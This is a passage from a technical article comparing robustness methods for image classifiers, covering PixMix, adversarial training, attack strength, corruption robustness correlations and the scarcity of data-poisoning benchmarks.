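3. In each round, choose either a freshly altered copy of the original photograph or a picture from the collection, with equal probability. Blend it in by addition or multiplication, using random weights.
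4. Train on the result with the photograph's original label.

By these rules, about 10% of photographs come through unchanged, and about 39% contain no fractal or visualisation.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose these pictures because they have a lot of structure, whereas random noise has almost none. But on CIFAR-100, most of the improvement on corrupted images came from the mixing itself. Ordinary training gave a 50.0% error rate on corrupted images. Mixing each photograph only with altered copies of itself lowered this to 34.1%, and adding the fractals and visualisations lowered it further to 30.5%. The pictures mattered more for calibration error, which fell from 31.2% to 15.5% without them and to 8.1% with them.

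### Six measures on CIFAR-10

The table compares PixMix with ordinary training and three earlier methods: CutMix and AugMix, which alter the training photographs, and outlier exposure, which adds unfamiliar ones. "Label flips" measures consistency by counting how often the predicted label changes between neighbouring frames as an image gradually shifts, zooms or brightens. The calibration column is for corrupted images. Lower is better in every column except AUROC.

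| CIFAR-10 | Clean error | Corruption error | Label flips | Error under attack | Calibration error | AUROC, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 26.4% | 3.4% | 91.3% | 22.7% | 0.919 |
| CutMix | 4.0% | 26.5% | 3.5% | 92.1% | 18.6% | 0.920 |
| AugMix | 4.3% | 12.4% | 1.7% | 86.8% | 9.4% | 0.892 |
| Outlier exposure | 4.6% | 25.1% | 3.4% | 92.9% | 13.0% | 0.984 |
| PixMix | 4.2% | 9.5% | 1.7% | 82.1% | 3.7% | 0.970 |

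CutMix has the lowest clean error but doesn't reduce the error on corrupted images. AugMix halves the corruption error but makes unfamiliar images harder to detect. Outlier exposure is best at detecting unfamiliar images and also improves calibration, but it makes the network slightly easier to attack. PixMix is the only method here that improves every measure. Its lead over AugMix may be partly because Hendrycks and colleagues left out a part of AugMix's loss that needs at least three times the memory.

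The AUROC column also overstates PixMix's performance somewhat, because three of the seven kinds of unfamiliar image were random noise or computer-generated blobs. In a separate test with photographs of places as the familiar data, PixMix scored a perfect 1.000 on those three, while ordinary training averaged 0.539. On the four kinds that were real photographs, PixMix averaged 0.784, ordinary training 0.719 and outlier exposure 0.853.

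### What adversarial training costs on ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues included adversarially trained networks in a comparison of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, but not in the CIFAR-10 comparison. Corruption error and label flips are given as percentages of the rates for AlexNet, the older baseline network.

| ImageNet | Clean error | Corruption error | Label flips | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted | AUROC |
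|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 78.2 | 58.0 | 5.6% | 12.0% | 0.797 |
| CutMix | 22.9% | 77.8 | 60.3 | 6.2% | 9.1% | 0.784 |
| AugMix | 22.8% | 71.0 | 52.7 | 4.5% | 9.2% | 0.842 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 45.5% | 92.6 | 38.5 | 15.5% | 10.2% | 0.698 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 37.2% | 85.5 | 29.2 | 11.3% | 9.7% | 0.789 |
| PixMix | 22.6% | 65.8 | 51.1 | 3.6% | 6.3% | 0.857 |

L∞ adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 nearly doubled the clean error. It also raised the corruption error, made the network worse at detecting unfamiliar images and almost tripled the calibration error on clean images. L2 training did less damage on most measures.

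Adversarial training made networks' labels more consistent in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, although they write that it improves only adversarial robustness. The two adversarially trained networks changed their labels least often, and the L2 network did so about half as often as the ordinary one. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding that such networks lose less accuracy between neighbouring video frames. However, a network that gives every frame the same wrong label also counts as consistent, so some of this consistency may come from repeated errors. The benefit also depended on how the images changed. The L∞ network changed its labels far less often than the ordinary one in falling snow (15 against 63) but more often when the brightness changed (80 against 62), much as adversarial training hurts under fog and low contrast.

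Hendrycks and colleagues left attacks out of the ImageNet comparison table because accuracy fell to zero for every method they tested, even with a budget of 2/255. They presumably didn't mean the adversarially trained networks, since the L∞ network had trained against changes four times as large. The table therefore shows the drawbacks of adversarial training but not its main benefit, resistance to attacks.

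### How strong the attacks were

The attack on the CIFAR-10 networks used 20 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. The network trained with PixMix still labelled only 17.9% of attacked images correctly, compared with 8.7% for ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 45.8% against 20 steps at the full 8/255, so PixMix is not a serious defence against evasion. *S²-FracMix* (2026), which adds fractals only to the most important regions of each photograph, is not one either. Its error under attack on CIFAR-100 was 89.2%, compared with 92.9% for PixMix.

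Some of PixMix's small gain may disappear under a better attack, because PGD can badly overestimate the robustness of networks that never trained on attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that trains on randomly noised copies of images and gives extra weight to those with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, its accuracy was 41.79% under ten steps of PGD and 33.45% under 20. Its accuracy fell to zero under an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's, which maximises a different loss.

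*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar collapse on ImageNet. It scores 326 publicly available networks on nine measures. One is robustness to attack, defined as the share of clean accuracy that a network keeps. Networks trained for 600 passes through the data with modern techniques, but not on attacks, kept 0.47 of their accuracy under PGD and the single-step attack, almost as much as adversarially trained networks (0.52). Under AutoAttack they kept 0.05, while the adversarially trained networks kept 0.68. AutoAttack contains versions of PGD, so the rise from 0.52 to 0.68 suggests that the AutoAttack test allowed smaller changes to the images, which makes the first group's collapse more striking.

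The choice of attack also changed which networks ranked highest overall. Hesse and colleagues combine the nine measures by counting how many standard deviations a network is above or below average on each. None of the top five networks had adversarial training when the weaker attacks were used, but all five did when AutoAttack was used. Almost every other network scored close to zero against AutoAttack, so a robust one could be more than 20 standard deviations above average on that measure, enough to outweigh lower scores on the others.

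### Correlations between robustness to attack and to corruption

Across all 326 networks, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruption (p = 0.84). A common cause would tend to produce a positive correlation. The correlation was positive among transformers and negative among convolutional networks, but the negative correlation disappeared for convolutional networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

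The result depends heavily on which networks are in the sample. An earlier study had found that the two kinds of robustness are positively correlated, and Hesse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 when they restricted their analysis to networks like those in that study.

The networks trained with modern techniques may explain part of the disagreement. Hesse and colleagues tested three versions of this training on 19 networks each, so up to 57 of the 326 networks could have been trained this way. All three versions scored well under PGD but kept only 4% to 6% of their accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 50% for ordinary training. Networks like these would lower the overall correlation. The 4% to 6% is surprisingly low for training that includes data augmentation, so the test may have a problem.

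Comparing matched networks avoids some of these problems. In 11 pairs of networks with similar designs, adversarial training lowered average accuracy on clean images from 82% to 74%. The average share of that accuracy kept on corrupted images fell from 0.66 to 0.62, which was not statistically significant. Multiplying these averages gives a drop in accuracy on corrupted images from about 54% to 46%, mostly because the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on clean images. Calibration tended to get slightly worse.

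*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests models on tasks other than classification. It covers 76 models for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and 61 for object detection, which draws boxes around objects. Each model's score is its worst result over several attacks or over all the corruptions at medium severity.

- **Segmentation:** L∞ attacks at 8/255 made almost every model fail completely, which left nothing to correlate. Under L2 attacks, robustness to attack and to corruption had a positive but not strong correlation.
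- **Detection:** There was no correlation between the two. Models that did better on ordinary images also did better on corrupted ones, but not reliably better under attack.

The detection result is weak evidence that the failures are unrelated. Nearly all the detectors broke down under a few realistic corruptions, such as motion blur that accounts for scene depth, so their worst-case scores were very low. When every model scores near the bottom of the scale, a correlation is hard to see even if it exists.

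The same problem affects an experiment in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) that forced vision transformers to pass information through narrower and narrower layers. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, and accuracy on clean images fell too, while robustness to attack stayed low throughout. The paper takes this as evidence that vulnerability to attack isn't simply a lack of capacity. That may be right, but robustness started near zero, so it couldn't have fallen much.

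### Accuracy kept and accuracy overall

Comparisons also depend on whether a score counts every image or only those the network labels correctly without noise. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 networks and concluded that adversarial training usually protects against random noise better than training on noise does. Their noise scores leave out images that a network mislabels even without noise, so those mistakes don't lower its score.

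The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 0.03 (about 8/255) or 0.12 to each colour value. The last two columns give the approximate accuracy on all images, calculated by multiplying the score by clean accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score, noise 0.03 | Score, noise 0.12 | All images, 0.03 | All images, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
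| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 99.4% | 85.3% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

Adversarial training has the highest score at both noise levels, but over all images it is about nine points behind noise training in mild noise and level with it in strong noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong adversarial training may leave little practical need for methods aimed at random noise. These figures support that suggestion only for someone who also needs protection from attacks, because noise training provides almost none.

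*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) found the same ambiguity in medical images. The ABMIL model kept the largest share of its clean performance under corruption and both attacks tested, but started from a lower level on most datasets. ZACH-ViT kept a smaller share, but ranked first on clean images, on corrupted images and under the single-step attack, and second under PGD.

### Why poisoning is usually missing

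None of these comparisons includes poisoned training data. Researchers can download a finished network and test it on corrupted or attacked images, but to measure its resistance to poisoning they must train it again on tampered data. Hesse and colleagues estimate that retraining their 326 networks on one new dataset would take 3,260 hours, assuming only ten hours per network. Each poison in a benchmark would add about as much training time.

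Software for such tests is also scarce. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) surveyed 11 libraries for testing the security, privacy and fairness of models, and found none suited to measuring how a defence against one risk affects the others. Their own library includes evasion attacks, backdoors, adversarial training and the removal of suspicious training data, so a researcher can train a network adversarially and then test how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor. It also covers privacy, which adversarial training can weaken. It has no measures for image corruption, calibration or unfamiliar inputs, so comparing all the failures would still require several sets of tools.
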